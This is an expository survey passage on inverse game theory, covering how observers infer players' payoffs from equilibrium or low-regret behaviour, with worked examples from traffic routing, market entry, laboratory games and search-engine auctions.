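The right standard here is correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $p$ over joint actions such that no player, on being assigned an action, would gain by taking a different one. For the row player in a game with two rows and two columns, this means

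$$p_{TL}(a-c)+p_{TR}(b-d)\ge0,\qquad p_{BL}(c-a)+p_{BR}(d-b)\ge0,$$

where $p_{TL}$ is the probability of top and left together, and so on. With the hunters, these inequalities become $a\ge c$ and $d\ge b$, which the true payoffs satisfy. If the players instead choose independently, the two inequalities point in opposite directions and together give back the equation for mixed play. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

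### Games with many players

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten drivers who each choose between roads A and B, a full payoff table has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ entries for each driver. If drivers care only about delay, and the delay on a road depends only on how many cars use it, then 20 numbers describe the game. Games whose payoffs depend on a small number of parameters are called succinct. Another example is a graphical game, in which a network links the players and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions.

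Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, ask when an observer can find payoffs for such games efficiently. They use correlated equilibrium, which covers Nash equilibrium as a special case. In the games they consider, each joint action brings about certain outcomes, such as "I am on road A with five other cars", and a player's payoff is the sum of the values $v(o)$ of the outcomes $o$ that occur. If the players choose independently, the observer has to find values such that

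$$\sum_o \big[P(o\mid j)-P(o\mid k)\big]\,v(o)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every action $j$ that the player uses and every alternative $k$. Here $P(o\mid j)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ when the player takes action $j$ and the others play as observed.

This is a linear program, which is easy to solve if the observer can compute the probabilities. Summing them over every joint action would take exponential time, but the structure of the game often allows a faster method. In the road example, which is a congestion game, the observer needs the probability that exactly five other drivers take road A, and can calculate it by considering one driver at a time. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that similar methods exist for graphical games, other congestion games, scheduling games and several other families. In all of these, an observer who knows the structure can find payoffs that fit the observed play in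 polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The observed equilibrium must also have a short description, since a list of probabilities for all joint actions would itself be exponentially long. Kuleshov and Schrijvers conclude that it is easy to find payoffs that explain a Nash equilibrium, even though computing one from known payoffs is intractable with as few as two players.

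Knowing the structure also lets an observer combine evidence from different games. Suppose that one day six drivers take road A and four take road B, and nobody would gain by switching. A driver who left A would be the fifth on B, so $d_A(6)\le d_B(5)$, where $d_A(6)$ is the delay on A with six cars. For the same reason, $d_B(4)\le d_A(7)$. On another day two of the drivers stay at home and the rest split five and three, which gives $d_A(5)\le d_B(4)$ and $d_B(3)\le d_A(6)$. Together, the two days show that

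$$d_A(5)\le d_B(4)\le d_A(7)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_B(3)\le d_A(6)\le d_B(5).$$

An observer who didn't know that delays depend only on the number of cars would have to treat the second day as a new game with eight players and new payoffs, and could not combine the inequalities.

If the structure is unknown too, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this for graphical games by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of making each of many variables true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause might be "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Each variable becomes a player with two actions, true and false, and each clause becomes a separate game in which its three players take the actions that would satisfy it. In each game, a hidden link connects one of these three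 players to an extra player. A player's payoffs may depend on whether they have the link, but are otherwise the same in every game. The construction forces players to be indifferent when they don't have the link, and a further assumption rules out players who are always indifferent. Linked players must therefore strictly prefer one action, and it must be the same action in every game where they have the link. A player who chose true in one game and false in another can't have had the link in both, so any set of links that fits all the games gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

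With a single game and ten candidate networks, an observer could solve ten linear programs. The problem becomes hard when there are many games, each with its own unknown network, because $m$ games with three candidates each allow $3^m$ combinations. The result therefore matters most to someone who wants to pool evidence from many games without knowing who affects whom in each.

Later papers also describe payoffs with a few parameters. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies the approach to traffic simulation, models each player's payoff as a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, so only the weights are unknown.

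### Some payoffs and the true payoffs

Kuleshov and Schrijvers aim to find some payoffs that fit the behaviour, or to report that none exist. This is enough to test a model. If drivers' choices fit no possible list of delays, either the drivers weren't in equilibrium or their payoffs depend on something other than delay. Payoffs must be restricted to delays for this test, because constant payoffs would otherwise fit any behaviour. Finding some payoffs is also enough to predict that the players will go on as before.

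As with the hare hunter earlier, the observed play isn't enough to predict how the players will respond to a change. The equation $2a+b=2c+d$ still holds if all four payoffs change sign, so a row player with the opposite preferences would fit the observations equally well. If the column player started going left every time, the stag hunter would choose top, but the player with opposite preferences would choose bottom. An observed equilibrium without mixing can mislead in other ways. For two hunters who both hunt stag, Freihaut and Ramponi give payoffs that fit this behaviour but also make it an equilibrium for one to hunt stag while the other hunts hares.

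Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's payoff parameters to sum to 1, which excludes the all-zero solution. In graphical games, this still allows constant payoffs. To avoid constant payoffs, they propose making the parameters non-negative and choosing the ones with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But entropy is highest when all the parameters are equal, so this rule would select constant payoffs.

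In a later paper with the same main title, *Inverse Game Theory*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat general games with many players and test their method on price competition and traffic networks, among others. They choose the incenter of the set of payoffs that fit, roughly the point furthest from the set's edges. Small errors in the data affect this choice less, but being in the middle of the set does not make payoffs more likely to be true. An observer who wants the true payoffs needs further evidence, such as the second day on the roads, or needs to keep the whole set.

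### Shoppers and firms

Economists were inferring aims from choices long before this work. In the theory of revealed preference, which Samuelson began in the 1930s, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals that they like the first at least as much. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that followed. A shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have made any purchases, so the theory also assumes that more is better. The shopper must then strictly prefer the basket they bought to any cheaper one.

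This rules out cycles of purchases like the earlier one with apples and pears, as well as longer cycles through several baskets. Afriat's theorem, the basis of the test that Snow and colleagues applied to radars, shows that the theory excludes no other behaviour. If the purchases contain no such cycle, some concave utility function explains them all, so no list of purchases can show that a shopper's utility isn't concave. Varian later named the condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Kuleshov and Schrijvers borrow the practice of describing the possible utilities with linear inequalities, which narrow the possibilities as observations accumulate.

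A shopper takes prices as given, whereas a firm's best choice depends on its competitors. Economists who study entry into markets face an inverse game of this kind. In a standard model, which de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, uses throughout his survey, each of two firms decides whether to enter. A firm that stays out earns nothing, and firm $i$ earns

$$\pi_i=x_i^{\top}\beta_i+\Delta_i y_j+u_i$$

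if it enters. Here $x_i$ contains things the analyst can measure, such as the population of the area, and $y_j$ is 1 if the other firm enters and 0 if not. The firms know $u_i$ but the analyst doesn't. The analyst observes many markets and wants to estimate the weights $\beta_i$ and the effect of competition, $\Delta_i$.

Suppose either firm would earn 2 by entering alone, but each would lose 1 if both entered. Then firm 1 entering alone is an equilibrium, and so is firm 2 entering alone. The payoffs don't determine which will happen, so the analyst can't calculate the probability of the observed entries, and ordinary statistical estimation needs that probability. This problem doesn't arise when an observer only has to check whether one observed strategy is an equilibrium. It arises here because the hidden $u_i$ differ from market to market, and the analyst has to work out what firms would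 have done for each possible value.

An example by Jovanovic, which de Paula discusses, shows how much the inferred payoffs can depend on how firms choose between equilibria. Each of two firms would lose a random amount between 0 and 1 by entering alone, with all amounts equally likely. If both enter, each firm's payoff is higher by $\Delta$. Staying out together is always an equilibrium. Entering together is also an equilibrium if both losses are below $\Delta$, which happens with probability $\Delta^2$. Suppose both firms enter in 16% of markets. If firms always enter together when that is an equilibrium, then $\Delta^2=0.16$ and $\Delta=0.4$. If they do so a quarter of the time, then $\Delta^2=0.64$ and $\Delta=0.8$. Without knowing how often they do so, the analyst can say only that $\Delta$ is at least 0.4 and below 1.

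Economists have found several ways around the problem. In the model where competition hurts both firms, every equilibrium without mixing has the same number of entrants, though which firms enter can differ. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore estimated a model of entry by car dealers from the number of entrants, and Berry used the same idea for airlines. This approach can fail when there are more than two firms and their payoffs differ. Tamer instead looked for markets in which one firm's decision is almost certain, so that the other firm faces an ordinary single-actor choice. In airline data, for example, long routes are much less profitable for Southwest but not for the traditional carriers, so the possibility of Southwest entering has little effect on the traditional carriers' decisions there.

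Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, add the choice between equilibria to the model and estimate it together with the payoffs. They apply the method to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California. An analyst can then simulate the effects of a new policy, but de Paula warns that a wrong assumption about how firms choose between equilibria would probably distort the estimated payoffs as well. The policy might also change which equilibrium firms expect one another to play.

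### If people do not play equilibria

These methods would be of limited use if people rarely played equilibria. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had students play a series of games once each for money. In one game, the row player got 80 cents if the two players' choices were top and left or bottom and right, and 40 cents otherwise. The column player got 40 cents when the row player got 80, and 80 cents otherwise. Two other versions differed only in the row player's payoff for top and left.

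| Row player's payoff for top and left | Equilibrium: top, left | Observed: top, left |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 cents | 50%, 12.5% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 cents | 50%, 91% | 8%, 80% |

In equilibrium, the row player should choose top half the time in all three versions, because the column player's payoffs never change. But the row players mostly chose the row that offered them the higher payoff. Goeree and Holt note that a similar anomaly persisted when people played repeatedly in an earlier experiment by Ochs.

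In the 320-cent version, column players chose left 16% of the time. An observer who assumed Nash equilibrium would infer from this that the row player's advantage from top when the column player goes left is 5.25 times the advantage from bottom when the column player goes right. The true ratio is 7, so the estimate is not far off. Row players chose top 96% of the time, from which the observer would infer that the column player gains 24 times as much from choosing correctly against bottom as against top. The true gains are equal, at 40 cents each, so the larger error is about the column player, whose payoffs the experimenters had not changed.

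An observer could reply to the objection by using a weaker standard of good play, but it has to be weaker in the right way, as another of Goeree and Holt's games shows. Two players each name an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one also pays the other a penalty. Each player always does best by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the penalty. Close to 80% of participants named 180 when the penalty was 180 cents, but about the same share named 300 when it was 5 cents.

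Some economists replace Nash equilibrium with rationalizability, which requires only that each action be a best response to some reasonable belief about the others. In this game, 180 is also the only rationalizable choice and the only choice in any correlated equilibrium, so neither standard explains why people named 300. But if both players name 300 and the penalty is 5 cents, either could gain only 4 cents by naming 299 instead. With a penalty of 180 cents, the gain would be 179 cents. A standard that allows a small regret therefore explains the behaviour in both versions. It also explains the 320-cent game, in which the column players lost only about 6 cents on average by not always going right. Waugh and colleagues and Nekipelov and colleagues both use such standards.

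Tolerating regret widens the set of payoffs that fit, but assuming imperfect play can also make inference easier. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds. It gives a provably efficient method for a responder who makes mistakes, although similar problems are intractable if the responder is perfectly rational. The choices of perfectly rational players show only which action is best for them. If players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, as models of noisy play assume, the frequency of their mistakes also shows how much better the best action is.

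## Regret as a weaker standard than equilibrium

An observer who assumes only that players have little regret can explain behaviour like that of the students who named 300 cents. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) gives reasons to prefer this assumption to equilibrium in online auctions. Bidders may find best responses too hard to compute, there is often more than one equilibrium, and the competition keeps changing, which leaves many bidders still learning what works.

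Low regret is easier to achieve than equilibrium. A player can reach it over many rounds by shifting towards actions that would have done better in the past, without knowing the other players' payoffs or predicting what they will do next. If all the players follow suitable rules of this kind, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* gives this as a reason to use correlated equilibrium for traffic, where drivers keep adjusting to one another and their shared history coordinates them as a traffic light would.

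### Correlated equilibrium in terms of regret

A player's regret depends on which alternatives we compare with what they did. Waugh and colleagues describe the alternatives as deviations. Suppose a signal draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player their part of it. A deviation $f$ for player $i$ is a rule that replaces some of the actions assigned to that player, and the player's expected gain from following it is

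$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\big[u_i(f(a))-u_i(a)\big],$$

where $f(a)$ is the joint action after player $i$ alone has changed. A fixed deviation plays one action whatever the signal was. A switch replaces one particular action with another and leaves the rest alone. A swap may replace every action with a different one. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains from any swap, and an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than $\epsilon$.

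A player with ten actions has ten billion swaps, which can change every action at once, but only 90 switches, which replace a single action with another. The gain from the best swap is at most the number of actions times the gain from the best switch, so an observer can check the switches alone and conclude that no swap helps if no switch does.

Checking only fixed deviations is a weaker test than checking for correlated equilibrium. Suppose a commuter takes the train on half of all days and gets 10, when the bus or the car would have given 0. On the other days the commuter takes the bus and gets 4, when the car would have given 6 and the train 0. The average is 7. Always taking the train would average 5, the car 3 and the bus 2, so the commuter has no regret relative to any fixed choice. But switching to the car on the bus days would raise the average to 8, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.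 With only two actions, the two tests are equivalent.

### Predicting play without knowing the payoffs

Waugh and colleagues published their method in 2011, and a longer version first appeared in 2013. The observer sees some joint actions, doesn't know the payoffs, and wants to predict how the same players will behave. The observer does know which features of an outcome the players might care about. For drivers these could be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still. Player $i$'s payoff from joint action $a$ is a weighted sum of the features,

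$$u_i(a\mid w)=w^{\top}\phi_i(a),$$

with unknown weights $w$ that all the players share. An observer who thinks that the players differ can give each player a separate copy of the features.

The only assumption about the players is that they prefer joint behaviour with less regret. Let $\sigma$ be their actual behaviour and $\hat\sigma$ the prediction. The prediction should have no more regret than the actual behaviour under the true weights, but the observer doesn't know these, and so demands it under all weights:

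$$\text{Regret}(\hat\sigma\mid w)\le\text{Regret}(\sigma\mid w)\qquad\text{for every } w.$$

Here regret means the most that any player could gain from any deviation. If the condition failed for some $w$, and those were the true weights, the players would prefer what they actually did to what the observer predicted.

These infinitely many conditions reduce to a finite list. Suppose drivers care only about time and fuel, and choose between roads A and B. In the observed behaviour, switching from A to B would on average add 2 minutes and save 1 unit of fuel, written $(-2,1)$. Switching from B to A would save 1 minute and use 3 more units of fuel, written $(1,-3)$. Not switching is $(0,0)$. These three points are the corners of a triangle. A prediction meets all the conditions exactly when its own points, one for each switch, lie inside the triangle or on its edge.

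Suppose a prediction implies that switching from A to B would add 1 minute and save 1 unit of fuel. The point $(-1,1)$ lies outside the triangle. A driver who values a unit of fuel at 2 minutes would gain $-1+2=1$ from this switch. In the observed behaviour, the same driver would gain nothing by switching to B and lose 5 by switching to A. The prediction therefore has more regret than the observed behaviour for at least one possible driver, so the observer must reject it. For every point outside the triangle, some possible driver has more regret than in the observed behaviour.

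With more features and deviations, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape, and the condition is

$$r_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g \eta^f_g\, r_g(\sigma)\qquad\text{for every deviation } f,$$

where $r_f$ is the average change in the features under deviation $f$, and the weights $\eta^f_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each $f$. The equations are linear in the unknowns, so the acceptable predictions form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Waugh and colleagues call it the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. If the observed behaviour is an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium under the true payoffs, and the observer has checked all swaps, every prediction in the polytope is one too. The observer can guarantee this without ever learning the payoffs. An observer who knows that nobody likes delay has fewer weights to guard against, which makes the polytope larger.

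The polytope usually contains infinitely many predictions. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did for a single actor. They measure a prediction by its log loss, the average of $-\log\hat\sigma(a)$ over the outcomes that occur, which is low if the prediction gave those outcomes high probabilities. The maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss of any in the polytope.

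In practice, they solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which has a vector $\theta_f$ for each deviation instead of a probability for each outcome. They choose the vectors to minimize

$$\sum_f\max_g\,\theta_f^{\top}r_g(\sigma)+\log\sum_a\exp\Big(-\sum_f\theta_f^{\top}r_f(a)\Big),$$

and the predicted probability of an outcome is then

$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_f\theta_f^{\top}r_f(a)\Big).$$

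An outcome is unlikely if a player with weights $\theta_f$ would regret it. With seven drivers, four routes and four features, there are 84 possible switches between routes and so 336 numbers to find, compared with more than 23,000 in the original problem. Each step of the calculation still has to sum over all the outcomes, unless the game has a structure that allows a shortcut.

Since each $\theta_f$ multiplies features in the same way as $w$, it looks like a set of payoff weights. In the 2011 version, Waugh and colleagues combine them into one estimate,

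$$\hat w=\sum_f\pi_f\,\theta_f,$$

where $\pi_f$ is deviation $f$'s share of a fixed budget for the total size of the vectors. They call this "a natural estimate" but prove nothing about how close it is to the true weights.

### How many observations it takes

The method uses the data only to calculate the average feature changes $r_f$, and a modest sample is enough to estimate averages. Let $|\Phi|$ be the number of deviations, $K$ the number of features, and $\Delta$ the most that a deviation can change any one feature. Waugh and colleagues show that after

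$$M\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\Phi|K}{\delta}$$

observations, the regret in the sample exceeds the true regret by at most $\epsilon\Delta\lVert w\rVert_1$ for every $w$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The formula in the 2013 version requires a quarter as many observations.

For the seven drivers, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ give about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of outcomes but add fewer than 30 observations to this total. The guarantee covers only regret, so a prediction could have the right amount of regret and still give the wrong probabilities to particular outcomes.

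### The experiments

Waugh and colleagues first simulated seven drivers who each chose one of four routes home in rush hour, giving $4^7=16{,}384$ possible outcomes. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. Their true behaviour was an approximate correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff for the drivers. Waugh and colleagues compared their method with a smoothed count of how often each outcome occurred, a logistic regression on the features of the outcomes, and single-actor maximum-entropy IRL for each driver.

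ICE was the best predictor when observations were few, and 16 observations brought it close to its own best performance. The simple count overtook it only after about 10,000. ICE never learned the true behaviour exactly because, according to the 2013 version, the players were not rational by the method's definition. The method assumes players are indifferent between correlated equilibria with equal regret, but the simulation had picked the equilibrium that was best for the drivers as a group.

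In their 2011 conclusion, Waugh and colleagues write that the method did exceptionally well "after only 0.1% of the game had been observed", which is 16 observations divided by 16,384 outcomes. This percentage makes the task sound harder than it was. Each observation shows what all seven drivers chose, so the 16 observations contain 112 choices, and the drivers share the same few weights. With 14 drivers, 16 observations would be 0.000006% of the outcomes but would contain twice as many choices. The theory doesn't explain the result, because with 16 observations the 2011 formula allows an error larger than any possible regret, and the 2013 formula allows one more than half that size.

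They then used the observations from this game to predict behaviour in four altered versions of it. Their figures for log loss were:

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true behaviour has a loss of about 2.7, so ICE came fairly close, except with the extra driver. Waugh and colleagues put the loss from giving every outcome the same probability at about 6.8. With 16,384 outcomes, that loss should be 14 in bits, or 9.7 with natural logarithms, so the scale of these figures is unclear. The comparison could not include the counting method, because it cannot predict outcomes in a game without data from that game.

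The 2013 version adds two tests on real decisions. In the first, students in a laboratory at Harvard played a game for money in groups of four. In each of 50 rounds, they chose whether to enter a market. Entrants received about $10-kE$ each, where $E$ was the number of entrants and $k$ was unknown to the players, and those who stayed out received about zero. Waugh and colleagues used the last 25 rounds of each game, when behaviour had settled down. ICE predicted better than both logistic regression and simple counting at every sample size when the expected payoff was the only feature. With added features that summarized the earlier rounds, logistic regression did best on small samples and ICE on large ones. The players' history evidently carried much of the same information as the analysis of their regret.

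The second test used tax records of six mid-price hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. Each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which gives 729 possible outcomes. In over 80% of the 2,205 observations, no chain acted. Compared with simple counting, logistic regression reduced the log loss by 2.6%, single-actor IRL by 4.3% and ICE by 6.3%. All three methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act. ICE's advantage came entirely from predicting which chain would act, where we would expect strategic reasoning to help. Waugh and colleagues had to treat the chains as identical apart from how many hotels they owned, an assumption they acknowledge is wrong.

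### Payoffs or only predictions

These experiments measure how well the method predicts behaviour. Waugh and colleagues chose the true weights in the routing game, but they don't compare the estimate $\hat w$ with those weights. The abstract of the 2011 version presents the method as a way of "recovering a reward function" as well as predicting behaviour, while the 2013 abstract mentions only prediction.

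The example with two roads shows why $w$ is hard to recover. The observed drivers would not gain from either switch if they value a unit of fuel at between a third of a minute and 2 minutes. Any value in this range explains their behaviour perfectly, and more observations of the same behaviour would not narrow the range. The method requires predictions to be acceptable under every $w$, so it does not need to find the right one. It can produce a single $\hat w$ only because the entropy rule selects one.

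The method's success in altered games does not necessarily show that it learned what drivers want. Waugh and colleagues interpret that success as evidence of the benefits of learning payoff weights, but the method does not carry a single set of weights from the old game to the new one. It solves a new problem for each altered game, again requiring low regret under every $w$. It reuses the observed relation between possible motives and regret, and it assumes that behaviour with low regret in the old game has a counterpart with low regret in the new one.

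An observer can instead infer payoffs by searching directly for weights that make the players' regret small. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) minimize the sum of all players' regrets, averaged over the observations. If payoffs are linear in the weights, this problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Each step requires computing only each player's best response to what the others did, not an equilibrium of the whole game.

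They tested it on a simulated market in which 20 firms choose how much to sell in seven places. When the data were noisy, an existing method, which looks for weights that satisfy the mathematical conditions for equilibrium, gave degenerate estimates, while their method's estimates stayed accurate. They judge accuracy mainly by how well the weights predict the firms' behaviour under new conditions, and note that wrong weights can still predict perfectly.

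As usual, setting every weight to zero would fit perfectly, so Feik and colleagues fix the scale of the weights. The method can still reduce regret by putting weight on features that hardly change with the players' actions, because these features cause little regret whatever the players do. The fit then improves because the players appear nearly indifferent between their actions.

### Bidders who are still learning

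Payoffs in an auction can be measured in money, which fixes their scale. Nekipelov and colleagues study search-engine auctions, which run each time somebody searches. Advertisers bid for places beside the results and pay only when someone clicks. If an advertiser values a click at $v$, receives $P$ clicks and pays $C$ in total, its payoff is $vP-C$. The observer knows the clicks and payments, and can calculate what they would have been under other bids, so only $v$ is unknown.

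Nekipelov and colleagues assume that over a period such as a week, an advertiser does almost as well as with the best single bid in hindsight. This uses only fixed deviations, so bidders can meet it without being in a correlated equilibrium. For an alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta P(b')$ be the extra clicks it would have brought and $\Delta C(b')$ the extra cost. A value $v$ is consistent with a regret of at most $\epsilon$ if

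$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } b'.$$

The rationalizable set is the set of all pairs $(v,\epsilon)$ that satisfy these inequalities. Each inequality is linear in $v$ and $\epsilon$, so the set is convex.

Suppose a bidder gets 100 clicks for 50. A higher bid would have brought 130 clicks for 80, and a lower one 60 clicks for 20. The higher bid means 30 more clicks for 30 more, so a bidder with no regret values a click at 1 or less. The lower bid means 40 fewer clicks and a saving of 30, so the value must be at least $30/40=0.75$. If the bidder may have a total regret of up to $\epsilon$, the range becomes

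$$0.75-\frac{\epsilon}{40}\ \le\ v\ \le\ 1+\frac{\epsilon}{30}.$$

With $\epsilon=6$, the value lies between 0.6 and 1.2. The width of the range has grown from 0.25 to 0.6, though the bidder has lost at most 6 on a purchase of 50. The observer chooses how much regret to allow, since the right amount depends on how well the bidder learns.

If the bidder kept the same bid all week, every value from 0.75 to 1 gives zero regret, so the data can't separate them. If the bids varied, the bidder may have done better than any fixed bid would have, so regret can be negative. With only these two alternative bids, the lowest regret is about $-4.3$, at a value of about 0.86. Nekipelov and colleagues use a similar rule to get a single estimate, taking the value with the smallest relative regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's payoff that the bidder missed.

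The weaker assumption requires little extra data. Under mild conditions on how clicks and costs vary with the bid, the error in the estimated set shrinks in proportion to $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$ with $N$ sampled auctions, only slightly slower than the $N^{-1/3}$ that a method assuming equilibrium had achieved. However, the equilibrium rate is for estimating a value, whereas this one is for estimating a set, which may remain wide however much data there are.

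Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing. They chose nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each advertiser had many listings, each with its own bids. In a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value of a click. Around 30% of the listings had a relative regret of almost zero or less. The rest were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.4.

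They interpret this as a mixture of listings that have settled down and listings that are still learning, although they describe half the listings as stable, which doesn't match the 30%. High regret is also a problem for the method. If a bidder earned 40% less than the best fixed bid would have under the most favourable value, the assumption of little regret has failed, and there is little reason to trust the estimate. The bidder may be experimenting, or may want something other than clicks. Nobody outside the companies knows the true values, so the data can't settle the question.

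Later studies applied regret-based estimates where researchers could check them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) estimates a bidder's value as the number between 1 and 60 that minimizes the bidder's total regret, a rule that works for any form of auction. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) compares several estimates in two kinds of repeated game. Minimizing regret did somewhat better than methods that assume equilibrium, and absolute regret gave better estimates than the relative regret that Nekipelov and colleagues used. A third method was consistently better than both minimizing regret and assuming equilibrium. It averages all the candidate values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises. When many values fit almost equally well, as in the example above, small errors in the data affect this average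 less than they affect the single value with the least regret.

An observer needs more than the value of a click to predict a bidder's next bid, because many sequences of bids have little regret. Noti and Syrgkanis therefore estimate the learning rule as well (*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, 2020). In their main model, the bidder moves each new bid a small step in the direction that would have increased the last period's payoff. They estimate the value of a click with the averaging method, and the size of the steps from past bids.

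Noti and Syrgkanis tested this method on two weeks of Bing data covering 13 popular keywords and thousands of bidders. It predicted bids better than a model in which bidders always respond perfectly to the latest competition. Standard machine-learning forecasts, which don't model the bidders' aims, did about as well while the market stayed the same but significantly worse once it changed. The method's advantage in a changed market is better evidence that the inferred values are meaningful than a good fit to past bids would be. Its predictions improved further when the model allowed bidders to value having their ads seen as well as clicked. The simpler model had therefore left out part of what bidders want, and its estimates of the value of a click may have been wrong.

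In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the observer can intervene by paying the players according to what they do and sending them signals, and learns their payoffs from how they respond. If both hunters in the earlier example are hunting stag, a hunter would want to switch to hares once the payment for doing so rose slightly above 1, which shows that the stag was worth 1 more. The paper assumes that players learn without regret in the long run, and does not require them to be in equilibrium.

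### Inferring the rule behind the payoffs

In a market or on an online platform, payoffs often come from a rule set by someone else, such as a toll or a bonus scheme, and outsiders may not know it. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) try to infer such a rule from the actions of players who are learning to respond to it. The rule $M$ maps the joint action to a payoff for each player. The observer sees the actions in every round but none of the payoffs.

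The method starts with a guess at the rule, in the form of a neural network. For each round, it calculates what each player would have received from each possible action, given what the others actually did. Call these payoffs $u_i(\cdot,a_{-i}(t))$, where $a_{-i}(t)$ are the others' actions in round $t$. The method assumes that each player keeps a score for every action and updates it by

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\alpha\,u_i(\cdot,a_{-i}(t)),$$

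and then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i(a)}$, apart from occasional random experiments. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast players learn, and $\beta$ how strongly they favour high scores. This gives a probability for every action the observer saw. The method then adjusts the neural network to make the observed actions more probable, and repeats.

Players who are still learning try actions that they would avoid in equilibrium, and so reveal more about the rule. To show how much an observer can learn, An and Du analyse a simpler model in which players respond directly to the others' actions. If a player chooses action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and $a'$ with probability $p(a')$ in the same circumstances, then

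$$u_i(a)-u_i(a')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(a)}{p(a')}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an action that a player chooses three times as often as another is worth about 1.1 more to them. Choice frequencies determine only the differences in payoff between a player's own actions, so a payment that a player receives whatever they do can't be detected. This matters for one of the uses that An and Du propose, checking whether a platform's rules are fair, since a rule could be unfair because it pays a lump sum to some users and not others.

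The experiments tested the method on simulated learners under four kinds of rule. The first was an arbitrary rule, generated as a random neural network, for four players with five actions each. The next two were a congestion toll and a subsidy for contributions to a public good, each with three players and seven actions. The last applied to games with 40 to 300 players, in which payoffs depended on a player's own action and on how many others chose each action. They measured the error in the payoff differences and how well the inferred rule predicted behaviour after the players' way of learning changed.

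For the arbitrary rule, DIML had the smallest error on both measures of all the methods, including one that fits a separate payoff for every player and joint action. DIML may have benefited from having the same form as the true rule. For the toll and the subsidy, a method given the correct formula reduced the error in payoff differences almost to zero, and DIML was competitive without it. In the large games, the estimated payoff differences were accurate at every size, but the predictions of behaviour became worse as the number of players grew.

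These results depend on knowing how the players learn. When An and Du gave DIML the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong $\beta$, it did much worse, and its predictions of behaviour after a change were poor in every such test. Some of the error may be in scale. A player with half the $\beta$ and twice the payoffs behaves exactly the same, so an observer with the wrong $\beta$ can fit the actions perfectly and still get every payoff difference wrong by the same factor. An and Du also assume that the learning rule stays the same over time and that players explore enough to reveal it. All their learners were simulated, and in the successful tests the learners followed the rule that DIML assumed. An observer of real people would not know which rule they follow.

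## The set of payoffs that fit the same play

Most of the methods described so far use a rule such as maximum entropy to choose one payoff function among the many that fit. An observer can instead report the feasible payoff set, which contains every payoff function that rationalizes the observed behaviour. If two players are assumed to be in Nash equilibrium with strategies $x$ and $y$, the set contains every pair of payoff tables under which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

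Barbara and colleagues argue that reporting the set lets users choose from it later to suit their own purposes. One user may know that the game is symmetric, while another may want the incenter of the set. Economists have worked this way for some time. Jovanovic's example gave a range for $\Delta$, and Nekipelov and colleagues gave one for the value of a click. Each example had a single unknown number, so the set was an interval. A pair of payoff tables contains many unknown numbers, and the observed play may give no information about most of them.

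### Two hunters who both hunt stag

In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, an observer of the stag hunt sees both players choose Stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither would gain by switching to Hare alone:

$$R^1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R^1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),\qquad R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R^2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

There are no other conditions. The game has eight payoffs, four for each player, and the two comparisons involve only four of them. The other four can take any value. Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of payoffs that fit. In the first, Stag is always the better choice:

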